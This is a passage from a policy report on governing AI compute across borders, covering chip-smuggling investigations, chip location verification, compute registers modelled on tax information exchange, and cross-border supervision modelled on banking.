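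Large providers will probably be good at identifying their biggest customers, but whether they turn one away depends on the consequences of accepting it. A regulator could test this with the researchers' method. Its investigators would pose as customers and ask providers for a large cluster on behalf of a company with hidden owners, and the regulator would publish how many agreed. Testing small cloud companies would be especially useful, since a customer that the large providers refuse is likely to go to them next.

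### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

The United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, which made it the largest buyer in Southeast Asia (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*).

A background check on the company would have raised questions. It was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name and owner in March 2023. That November it gained another owner, a newly created company called Swiftdata. Singapore's register lists Tan Yong Pong as the sole director of both companies. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there.

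It is unclear who ran Megaspeed. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describes Alice Huang as its chief executive when American agents interviewed her in June 2025. Liang reports that she was a director only from March to November 2023, while the company says she left in August 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official she was "not as important" there as she claimed.

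None of this shows that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The two departments confirm that they are investigating possible export violations and promise to prosecute any criminal conduct "that may have occurred". They have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, but they announce no charges against Megaspeed in the statement.

On 23 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. One of them was a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed affiliate. The bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the bureau did not say any diversion had occurred. The bureau can list a company because of a risk, without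 proving an offence as a prosecutor would have to.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. If so, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not cut off Megaspeed's supply, although imports into Southeast Asia are not evidence of exports to China. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The official statement says that the Justice Department took over the criminal case after the site visit. Both could be true, since Commerce may have stopped its own work when Justice took the lead, but the two accounts suggest very different motives for stopping.

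Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). At the same hearing, he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

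More than two years after the investigation began, the public still doesn't know where all of Megaspeed's chips are. Better customer checks might have led Nvidia to refuse the company earlier, but they could not have located chips Megaspeed had already bought.

### Measuring where a chip is

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between a server and a chip. If a server sends a message to a chip and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

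The server also has to verify which chip is answering. It sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The server checks the signature against its records and measures how long the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be. If several servers in known places do this, the chip must be within range of all of them.

Network equipment, indirect cable routes and the signing itself all add delay, which can make a chip look farther away than it is but not closer. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might mean that the chip is far away or the network is busy, and no reply might mean that the chip is switched off. Either is a reason to ask for an explanation and perhaps send an inspector.

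This works well in Johor. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a round trip from a server in Singapore would take at least 19 milliseconds. A chip that replies in three milliseconds is within 300 km and can't be in China. Even if a cautious regulator used the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 50% faster than in fibre, the chip would still be within 450 km. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a local server would need a reply in little more than one millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary network delays alone could take that long.

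If all of Megaspeed's chips responded promptly from Malaysia, investigators could rule out that the company had shipped them to China, but they would not learn whether a Chinese company was using them over the internet. The method also depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip, and it works only on chips with the necessary hardware and software.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

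Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The department would choose the mechanism. The options include facility inspections, company declarations and messages that the chip must answer, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

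In early December 2026 the act was not yet law, and its supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

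The committee's text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, which weakens the association's objection. It also limits what the act could achieve, since the department could not demand hardware that doesn't exist yet. If the department settled for declarations by the companies, the act would add little, because smugglers would presumably make false declarations.

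Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the act calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a data centre could prepare for them. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks a year is too long to wait. The first objection seems right, and the department could address it when it writes the detailed rules. It could also act sooner, because the year is a maximum.

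Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has developed and deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. Reuters reported then that it would estimate a chip's location partly from how quickly the chip communicated with Nvidia's servers, which supports Foster's account of what is technically possible. But if the software is still optional, it mostly covers customers who don't mind Nvidia knowing where their chips are. Huang did not tell the committee how many chips run it.

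### What works now and what needs new hardware

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for overseeing compute and rated each one's readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists some of those ratings alongside the location check.

| Method | What it shows about location | What it shows about use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's billing and usage records | Which provider supplied the compute | Who paid, and for how much compute | Works now |
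| Software that classifies workloads | Nothing | Whether the customer is training a model | Works now if the customer cooperates |
| Know-your-customer checks | Nothing about the chips | Who the customer is | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Where large data centres are | Very little | Works now for rough detection |
| Response-time check | The greatest possible distance from a server | Nothing | Nvidia has deployed software |
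| Meter built into the chip | Nothing by itself | How many operations the chip has done | Needs research and development |

Customer checks get a lower rating than billing records, even though a single provider could start them immediately. Ansari sees coordination as the difficulty, because a customer that one provider refuses can go to another provider or another country.

Power monitoring could help find undeclared data centres. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs 29,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. That much power is difficult to hide from an electricity company. But a weather simulation on the same machines may draw similar power, and no published study measures how often a regulator would mistake one for the other.

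A meter inside the chip would answer the question that billing records can only bound, namely how much computing the chip has actually done. It would also work in a data centre whose owner rents to nobody. Ansari describes three ways to build one:

- Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, memory use and network traffic, and a regulator could use those. This is the cheapest approach and the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults, not for resisting an owner who wants to change them.
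- Designers could scatter small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when a licensed allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but all are physically exposed.
- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

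Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules in the near term, when providers are cooperative, and the sealed processor where regulators need more assurance. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If they started now, most chips in use would have meters between 2032 and 2034. Chips already in data centres would lack them, although owners will have replaced many of those chips by then. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over the same period, which would leave more companies to persuade.

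He also argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors use seals that a determined government could break, and the seals are useful because inspectors can see when somebody has broken one. An AI chip could be held to the same standard, but somebody would then have to visit the data centre to inspect it.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion study, found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for checking how finished models are run already have a commercial technical basis. That holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the users are not very sophisticated. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Customer checks are also harder at this stage than during training, because a provider has to deal with a huge number of small, often automated requests instead of a few large contracts.

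These ratings are one researcher's reading of other people's work, not test results. For the companion study, a second person re-rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. That is reasonable agreement, though the sample is small. The broad division between records that providers already keep and meters that nobody has built is much more reliable than any single rating.

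### Privacy and trust

Developers worry that a compute provider that monitors them for a regulator will learn their secrets, particularly when the provider also sells AI models, as Google and Microsoft do. Heim and colleagues answer that the provider already has most of the information it needs, and that total compute and the type of workload reveal little about how a model works. Their argument is persuasive for training, but monitoring the use of a finished model is more intrusive because the provider might have to look at what individual people ask it.

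Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, argue that when banks use software to decide which customers look suspicious, even the bank often finds the reasons hard to explain, and the software can reproduce biases in its training data. Banks are also forbidden to "tip off" a customer they have reported, so the customer may never learn what to contest. A cloud provider that used software to flag Chinese ownership or unusual workloads could treat its customers the same way.

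A developer with a $140 million order can insist that a person review the decision. A university or small company would find that harder, and the November rule's threshold corresponds to only 200 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Although the rule targets Chinese companies, a data centre has to check all its larger customers to find out which are Chinese. A regulator could reduce the harm by requiring providers to give reasons before they cut anyone off, and by allowing secrecy only for criminal investigations.

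Location checks have alarmed governments more. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "backdoors", and cited American lawmakers' calls to track chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and warned that adding them would give hackers a way to attack every customer.

The warning applies most strongly to a mechanism that can switch a chip off, which a location check doesn't need to do. The chip only has to sign a number and send it back, and the server uses the reply to estimate how far away the chip is, which the chip's exporter should already know. Nvidia or a regulator could publish the software so that customers can confirm it does nothing else. But a customer who fears the American government may doubt that the published version is the one on the chip, or that the next update will be as harmless.

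Foreign governments could reasonably object to American companies keeping records on everyone who trains a large model in their countries. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such record-keeping duties could hurt American providers' sales abroad, especially to public bodies, and that developers would move to countries with laxer oversight unless many countries adopted the scheme. Having each host state run its own timing servers and hold its own providers' records could ease the objection, but American officials would then have to rely on host states such as Malaysia to tell them what they found.

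## Sharing records between states

Tax authorities have relied on foreign governments for information for decades. A French official has no power over a Swiss bank, so he has to go through Switzerland to find out what a French resident keeps there. Since 2009, governments have sought such information from tax havens, which attract money by offering secrecy or low taxes, first through a patchwork of treaties and then through a system that covers nearly every large financial centre. Economists have measured the results of both.

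### Twelve treaties for each haven

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Every haven agreed within five days, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. By the end of the year, the havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

France and Switzerland agreed on their new terms that August. Some months later, recordings captured one of France's richest women and her wealth manager discussing what to do with two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or return it to France, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised to share information with France. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

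Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested whether other depositors reasoned the same way. They had quarterly figures for 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositors' country, so they could compare French deposits in Switzerland before and after the treaty with deposits that no treaty covered. They estimated this equation:

log(deposits) = α + β × treaty + country-pair effect + quarter effect

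The treaty term is 1 once the two countries have a treaty and 0 before. The country-pair effect controls for lasting features such as distance or a shared language, and the quarter effect controls for worldwide events such as the financial crisis. The estimate of β was −0.116, so a treaty cut deposits by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to multinational companies that had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of the total, as the researchers assumed, their deposits fell by about 22%.

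Most of that money seems to have gone to other havens. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

The evidence that money moved between havens is weaker than the evidence for the 11% figure, because the effect disappears when the researchers control for everything that changed in each haven in each year. But the steady total is hard to explain if evaders brought much of their money home. The owners of Swiss accounts did not become more honest either, since the share of interest they declared grew no faster in countries with a Swiss treaty than in countries without one.

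The 12-treaty rule let havens choose their treaty partners. Nearly a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did not help France or Germany. A complete network would have required about 11,000 treaties.

### Why asking yielded so little

Even a treaty with the right country was of limited use, because French officials had to name a taxpayer and show well-documented grounds for suspicion. They could not ask for a list of French residents with Swiss accounts.

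The United States made 894 requests for information under more than 80 tax treaties between 2006 and 2010. In 2008, one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if each request had concerned a different client of that bank, the requests would have covered less than 5% of those clients.

A compute regulator would have the same difficulty. If British officials could ask Malaysia about a developer only when they had evidence of a large training run there, they would never ask about a developer they hadn't heard of.

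### Automatic exchange

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which the United States passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report their American customers or lose part of their American income to a withholding tax. Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), and the first states began exchanging data under it in 2017.

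Suppose a Dane has an account in Singapore. The bank establishes where the customer lives and, if the account belongs to certain kinds of company, who controls the company. Once a year, whether or not anyone suspects the customer, it reports the balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to Singapore's tax authority. That authority sends the report to Denmark, where the Danish authority matches it to a taxpayer.

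A state can receive data only if it can also send them, which in practice excludes many poor countries. According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), reviewers also check that each state can keep the data confidential, and a state with serious problems receives no data until it fixes them. Curaçao has suspended its exchanges while it reviews its own safeguards.

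Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, counts 118 participating tax administrations by 2022. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) gives 116, which exchanged records of 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion in 2024. China takes part and sent data to 81 partners in 2025. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates also take part, which suggests that governments on different sides of the chip dispute can share sensitive commercial records.

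### What changed in Denmark

The best evidence on the CRS comes from Denmark, which receives about 650,000 reports a year. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, linked them to tax returns, wealth records and cross-border bank transfers for the whole population. They estimate that the exchange closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap:

- About 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden came back to Denmark.
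- Taxpayers began to declare another 20% themselves.
- A further 10% or so remains undeclared, but the tax authority can now see it and could collect the tax through audits.

To measure the first of these, the researchers compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in havens with transfers, such as wages and fees, from other people's haven accounts. The two moved together until 2012. After governments announced the new standard in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others, and almost all the increase came from the richest 1%.

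The 70% figure is uncertain because nobody can observe how much wealth would have stayed hidden, and the researchers' low and high scenarios are 56% and 95%. Denmark has a well-funded tax authority, so other countries may have gained less. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion worldwide fell to about a third of its former level, but Parrinello shows that this estimate draws on scenarios from the Danish case.

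According to Parrinello, the amount of wealth held offshore worldwide has not fallen. Much of it is still in the havens, but tax authorities now know about more of it. He cites a preliminary estimate that the wealth reported from havens is about 40% lower than the amount actually there. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, put coverage at 38% to 93%, depending on the country.

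The CRS has clearly worked better than the treaties of 2009. Governments made coverage nearly universal and replaced requests with automatic reports at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from either change. Automatic reports from only a dozen havens might have driven the money to the others, and a complete network of treaties that provided for records only on request might still have caught few people. A compute register probably needs both near-universal coverage and automatic reports.

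### Who has to report

Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, examined the system using a bank's leaked records from the Isle of Man, which covered more than 37,000 accounts. They compared what the bank held with what it appeared to have reported.

The bank had no duty to report 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. That duty fell on other firms, such as investment advisers, trust managers and companies that set up offshore structures for clients. Some of these firms were closely held, so a client could in effect be responsible for reporting his own wealth.

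The bank was responsible for the other 19%. It reported about half of that share, and loopholes exempted another 32% of it. For example, the bank did not have to report older company accounts holding less than $250,000, or companies based in the Isle of Man that counted as active businesses. The remaining 18% of the share looked reportable to the researchers, but the bank apparently did not report it. They can't tell whether the bank made mistakes, read ambiguous rules differently or had information that was missing from the leak.

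The bank itself reported less than a tenth of the wealth. The other firms may have reported some of the rest, and one offshore bank whose records leaked may not be typical. But the bank reported nearly all the accounts that people held in their own names, so the gaps were mainly in accounts held through companies. Companies with owners in participating countries were also about 10% more likely than others to close their accounts after the exchange was announced.

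Tax authorities have trouble matching company accounts even when they receive a report. Parrinello found that the authorities that shared figures could match 82% to 96% of accounts that individuals held directly. Denmark and Great Britain could match only 60% of the accounts of companies that merely hold investments. Entities held 3% of the accounts in a sample of 16 countries, but those accounts contained 48% of the wealth.

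### Enforcement at both ends

A state can join the CRS and pass the required law but do little to make its banks obey. In *Lost in Information*, Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023) studied transfers to Norway from accounts in 41 havens. They looked for accounts in one haven that belonged to somebody in another, such as a Swiss account owned by a Panamanian company, an arrangement evaders had long favoured. When the CRS took effect, transfers from such accounts rose by up to 73% if the haven enforced the rules strictly, but did not change if it enforced them weakly.

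The receiving state matters too, since countries with highly digitised tax administrations saw their residents' haven deposits fall by almost twice as much. Strict havens may differ from lax ones in other ways, but the results held when the richest countries were left out.

Sharing can fail because the sending state gains no tax from making its banks report properly, and the receiving state cannot audit those banks. Boas and colleagues measured the consequences using Danish banks' reports of transfers to and from abroad. They identified 20,383 people who had moved money to or from the same foreign account of their own in both 2019 and 2020. Each must have had that account at the end of 2019, yet Denmark could match only 48% of them to a report from abroad.

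Denmark could match only 68% of all reports from abroad, so some of the missing reports had arrived but were too poor to match. Allowing for this, the foreign banks had sent no report for about 30% of the people and 17% of the money. By contrast, a tax authority can order a domestic bank to fix unusable data.

### The largest financial centre stayed out

The United States never joined the CRS. Under FATCA it receives information about Americans' accounts abroad but sends less in return. The OECD notes that US agreements with many partners acknowledge the need for equal exchange and commit the American government to pursue it.

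Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that foreign deposits in havens fell by about $45 billion soon after the CRS came in, while foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. These totals fit the pattern of 2009, though they do not prove that the same people moved the same money. Money has also moved into assets the standard does not cover. Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property.

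The American decision would matter even more for compute. More than half of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, so a register without American data centres would miss most of what it was meant to record. States setting up a register should therefore judge its coverage by the share of the world's chips it includes rather than by the number of signatories. A register with a hundred members that had hardly any chips would be as little use as the havens' treaties with one another.

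### A register of large compute users

Several proposals already contain parts of such a register, which would need records of both large chip clusters and large uses of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a much stricter treaty, would require anyone with a chip cluster above a certain size to declare it to their own government, and would give international inspectors access to the declarations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that cloud providers report large uses of compute.

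The operator of the data centre should do the reporting, including when it uses the chips itself. The Isle of Man leak is a strong argument against letting the operator pass this duty to a smaller firm. If a reseller rents 10,000 chips and sublets them, the operator's contract can require the reseller to name its large customers. The operator knows how many chips the reseller has, so it can notice when the named customers account for only a few of them.

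A report from a data centre in Johor might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Site | 20,000 H100s in one building |
| Customer | A company registered in Singapore |
| Ultimate parent | A holding company in the Cayman Islands |
| Beneficial owners | Two founders with 30% each, living in Britain and India |
| Use over the past 12 months | 35 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^25 operations |
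| Type of work | Mostly training |

The number of operations again assumes 40% of peak 16-bit speed. The operator can take most of the other entries from its contracts and bills, but it has to investigate ownership. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests checking customers' details against domestic and international government registries. It also cites an American financial rule that counts anyone with substantial control of a company as a beneficial owner. The control test matters because five partners who each own 20% would all fall below the 25% ownership threshold.

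A register could not copy the CRS exemption for active businesses. The exemption lets a company avoid naming its owners if it earns most of its income from trade, on the theory that a firm with staff and premises is unlikely to be used to hide money. An AI developer with engineers and paying customers is that sort of firm, so the exemption would remove most of the companies the register is meant to cover.

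### Adding up the records

The reporting threshold has to be far below the level at which safety duties begin. If the duties start at 10^26 operations and an operator reports only customers who use more than 10^25 in a year, a developer could stay out of the register by spreading its run over a little more than ten operators. With a reporting threshold of 10^24, it would need more than a hundred. Performing 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour, so nearly all small customers would still fall below the threshold.

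Someone also has to combine the reports. If the Singapore company in the example rents another 36 million chip-hours in Spain, its total comes to slightly more than 10^26 operations. Under a copy of the CRS, Malaysia and Spain would both send their records to Singapore, which could add them together.

But the group could rent in Spain through an Irish subsidiary. Singapore would see only the Malaysian half and Ireland only the Spanish half. The Cayman Islands, as the home of the ultimate parent, might receive both, but its government has little reason to employ people who understand training runs. A joint office would avoid this problem if it received every record and added up each corporate group's use. The OECD's forum on tax transparency already manages the system through which states send their bank records, though a compute office would also have to analyse the data.

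The office would then alert the states with authority over the developer, the operator or the data centre. Each state would need a relevant law before it could act. Denmark could act on a report from Singapore because it already taxed foreign interest and dividends, whereas a state with no safety rules for developers could not act on a compute record.

### Where a compute register would have it easier

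The greatest advantage is the small number of large users. Heim and colleagues note that a scheme limited to frontier AI involves only a few AI firms and compute providers. A threshold of 10^24 operations would include more, but still far fewer than 171 million bank accounts. Officials could call an operator about a confusing record, which Denmark can't do for 650,000 reports a year.

Inspectors can also spot a large data centre from above by its buildings and waste heat, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes, whereas secret bank accounts have no such signs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds records from suppliers of specialised equipment, and checks of a site's design like those used in nuclear inspection, which could help reveal hidden rooms.

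Inspectors can also check an operator's records against the capacity of its chips. The Johor site's 20,000 H100s can supply at most 175 million chip-hours a year. If the operator names large customers who used 60 million and says that the rest went to small customers or stood idle, inspectors can ask for the bills or the electricity records. A tax authority has no comparable figure for how much money a foreign bank should report.

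Regulators could also use the Danish method of checking reports against a domestic source. A state could require its developers to declare what they spend on foreign compute, then compare those declarations with the operators' reports. An operator named in the declarations but missing from the reports would have to explain why.

These checks work best on big sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that training spread over many small clusters is harder to inspect. The register will not list the chips or customers of a cluster too small to declare.

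### Where bank accounts are a poor guide

When a tax authority receives a report on a bank account, the money is still there, and the authority can collect what the owner owes, often with a penalty. But once a customer has used compute, only a file of model weights remains, and it may already be in another country.

The CRS timetable would therefore be much too slow. States exchange each year's data the following September, so if a developer trained a model from January to April 2027, its home state would learn of it in September 2028, about 17 months after the run ended. Operators would instead have to report when a customer signs a contract above the threshold, then update the record about once a month. Authorities would still have only weeks to act, since a run of 10^26 operations can finish in about 100 days.

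Individual clients of the Isle of Man bank who were at risk of being reported were about 3% more likely to close their accounts in the three months before a reporting period began. A developer could not avoid a register this way if it counted use over the past 12 months, because chip-hours already used would still count.

Compute records are also a less direct measure of what regulators care about than bank records are. A record of interest on a hidden account shows the income that the state wants to tax, but heavy use of compute is only a rough sign of danger. A harmless weather model could therefore appear in the register while a smaller, more dangerous system did not.

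The most serious difference is political. When Singapore tells Denmark about a Danish account, it gives away a private person's secret, and Denmark gains tax revenue. When Singapore reports a training run, it may reveal how far a company has got with its next model, and perhaps how much computing power a government can use. Many states want data centres for strategic reasons, and Richardson and colleagues collected more than 1,000 quotations about the motives behind such projects and the difficulties they face. A government that regards its leading developer as a national asset may prefer to keep the developer's compute secret from rivals.

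The joint office could reduce what each state reveals by keeping individual records to itself and alerting governments only when a corporate group passes the limit. The office would hold no code or training data. But governments would have to trust its staff and computer security, and would surely insist on leaving out military and intelligence work. A developer with a defence contract could then ask its government to classify a commercial training run as secret.

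Exchanges may also stop when relations between states break down. Russia sent bank data to 69 partners in 2021, and the OECD's table shows "No data" for every year since.

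## Dividing supervision and obtaining evidence across borders

Governments can learn from a register that a developer is training a large model, but one of them still has to inspect the developer and, if necessary, stop it. Bank supervisors have divided such work between countries since the 1970s, because a bank can have its head office in one country and branches in dozens of others.

### The bank that nobody supervised

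After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974 and left foreign banks unpaid, the central banks of the leading economies set up a committee of supervisors in Basel. In September 1975 the committee agreed on guidelines, later called the Concordat, which Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981) reprints. Their basic aim was "to ensure that no foreign banking establishment escapes supervision".

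A branch is legally part of its parent bank, so the Basle Committee left it to the parent's home authority to judge whether the branch was solvent. A subsidiary is a separate company, so the host authority was mainly responsible for judging its solvency. The committee expected some gaps, because a home authority might regard an establishment as a bank when the host did not, and secrecy laws often stopped host authorities from sending reports to the home authority. *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the committee's Concordat and added that supervisors cannot be sure a bank is sound unless they can examine its worldwide business as a whole.

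The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was structured so that nobody could supervise the whole group. It operated in 73 countries. Its holding company and one of its main banks were chartered in Luxembourg, another main bank was chartered in the Cayman Islands, and the managers ran everything from London. Two audit firms each checked part of the group. *The BCCI Affair*, a 1992 US Senate report, concludes that the founder designed this structure specifically to evade regulation.

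Each authority had a reason to leave BCCI to someone else. According to *The Regulators*, the report's chapter on supervision, Luxembourg was legally responsible for the group, but 98% of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore mainly the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands.

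In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI incorporate its British business separately, so that the Bank of England could take the lead in supervision. The Bank discouraged the idea. That December, its examiners spent a week at BCCI's offices, and one examiner reported that the real head office was on six floors of a London building. He proposed offering BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved that office out.

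The authorities then tried sharing the supervision of BCCI. In 1987 they formed a "college" of regulators, which first met in April 1988. Its members heard about BCCI's enormous loans to a few borrowers but did not ask for a timetable to reduce them.

In early 1990 the auditors told the Bank of England they had found fraud. The Bank of England tried to keep BCCI open with money from the government of Abu Dhabi, and let BCCI move its headquarters and records there. The Bank of England also withheld information from the US Federal Reserve, which delayed the American investigation by about eight months. Regulators finally closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, two weeks after the auditors reported fraud on a significant scale and shortly before a New York prosecutor was expected to indict BCCI. A year later Abu Dhabi was still keeping many of the documents and 18 important witnesses from American investigators.

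### What supervisors changed in 1992

The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned some of the earlier principles into four standards:

- One home authority must be able to supervise the whole group. It has to receive figures on the group's global business, verify them, and be able to forbid corporate structures or foreign offices that get in the way.
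- A bank needs consent from both its home authority and the host authority before it opens an office abroad.
- Home authorities must have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices, by inspecting them or in some other way they find satisfactory.
- If a host authority finds that any of this is missing, it can restrict the bank or refuse it entry.

Under these standards, Britain should have asked whether Luxembourg could supervise BCCI. If the home authority can't supervise a bank, a host may admit it only if the host agrees to supervise the local offices itself. If either authority thinks the usual division of work doesn't suit a particular bank, it must consult the other. An authority that does nothing is taken to have accepted its share, so it can't later claim it thought someone else was responsible.

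The standards were not legally binding, and *Strengthening the Framework for Supervising International Banks*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described coordination between supervisors as "purely voluntary". Congress had already made similar conditions binding in 1991, when it barred foreign banks from entering the United States without consolidated home supervision and access to information. But *The Regulators* pointed out that a bank from a lax home country could still qualify.

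In *Basle Committee minimum standards*, Alford (1992) thought the new standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. That looks too harsh, since a host country that applied them would have turned BCCI away. But he was right to expect trouble in carrying them out. The Basle Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) proposed ways around the obstacles supervisors had met.

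A home authority can also be willing to supervise but too small to do it well. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in 2008, about 300,000 British savers had money in its London branch, which Iceland's regulator was responsible for supervising. European rules gave Britain little right to refuse the branch, so Britain lacked the protection the fourth standard offers.

### A developer in three states

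Suppose managers in London run an AI developer that trains its models in Johor and sells them in France. The banking standards suggest this division of work:

| State | What it inspects | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (home) | The group's total compute, safety tests, internal use of models and security, including at foreign sites | Any training run or release by the group |
| Malaysia (training site) | The building, the chips, usage records and physical security | The run in Johor |
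| France (customers), together with the EU | The released model and incidents involving it | Sales in the EU |

Britain gets the widest role because the managers are there and someone has to add up work done in several countries. If the company were registered in Bermuda but run from London, Britain should still be the home supervisor. BCCI's history is a strong argument against choosing the home supervisor by registered address alone.

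Before a large run began, the developer would need consent from both Britain and Malaysia. Malaysia would first check whether Britain had an authority able to supervise the whole company. Britain would currently fail that test. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the country's AI Security Institute examines leading models before release but has no legal power to make companies share them. Malaysia would therefore have to refuse consent or supervise the run itself.

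In an emergency, each state should probably be able to suspend the part of the system on its territory immediately and explain afterwards. Malaysia might misuse this power in a commercial dispute, so the suspension could lapse after a week or two unless Britain confirmed it. Both states would have to agree to restart the system.

Some of the banking model does not carry over to AI. A branch belongs to its bank, but the data centre in Johor may belong to an American cloud provider, which brings in a fourth state. The developer may never open an office in Malaysia, so consent would have to attach to the contract for a large training run. Closing a bank freezes its accounts, but stopping a developer does not stop other people from using weights they have already copied. BCCI needed official approval and some months to move its records to Abu Dhabi, while a developer could move its training logs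 in an afternoon, so the home supervisor should require a copy of those logs in Britain from the first day of the run.

### Asking another state for evidence

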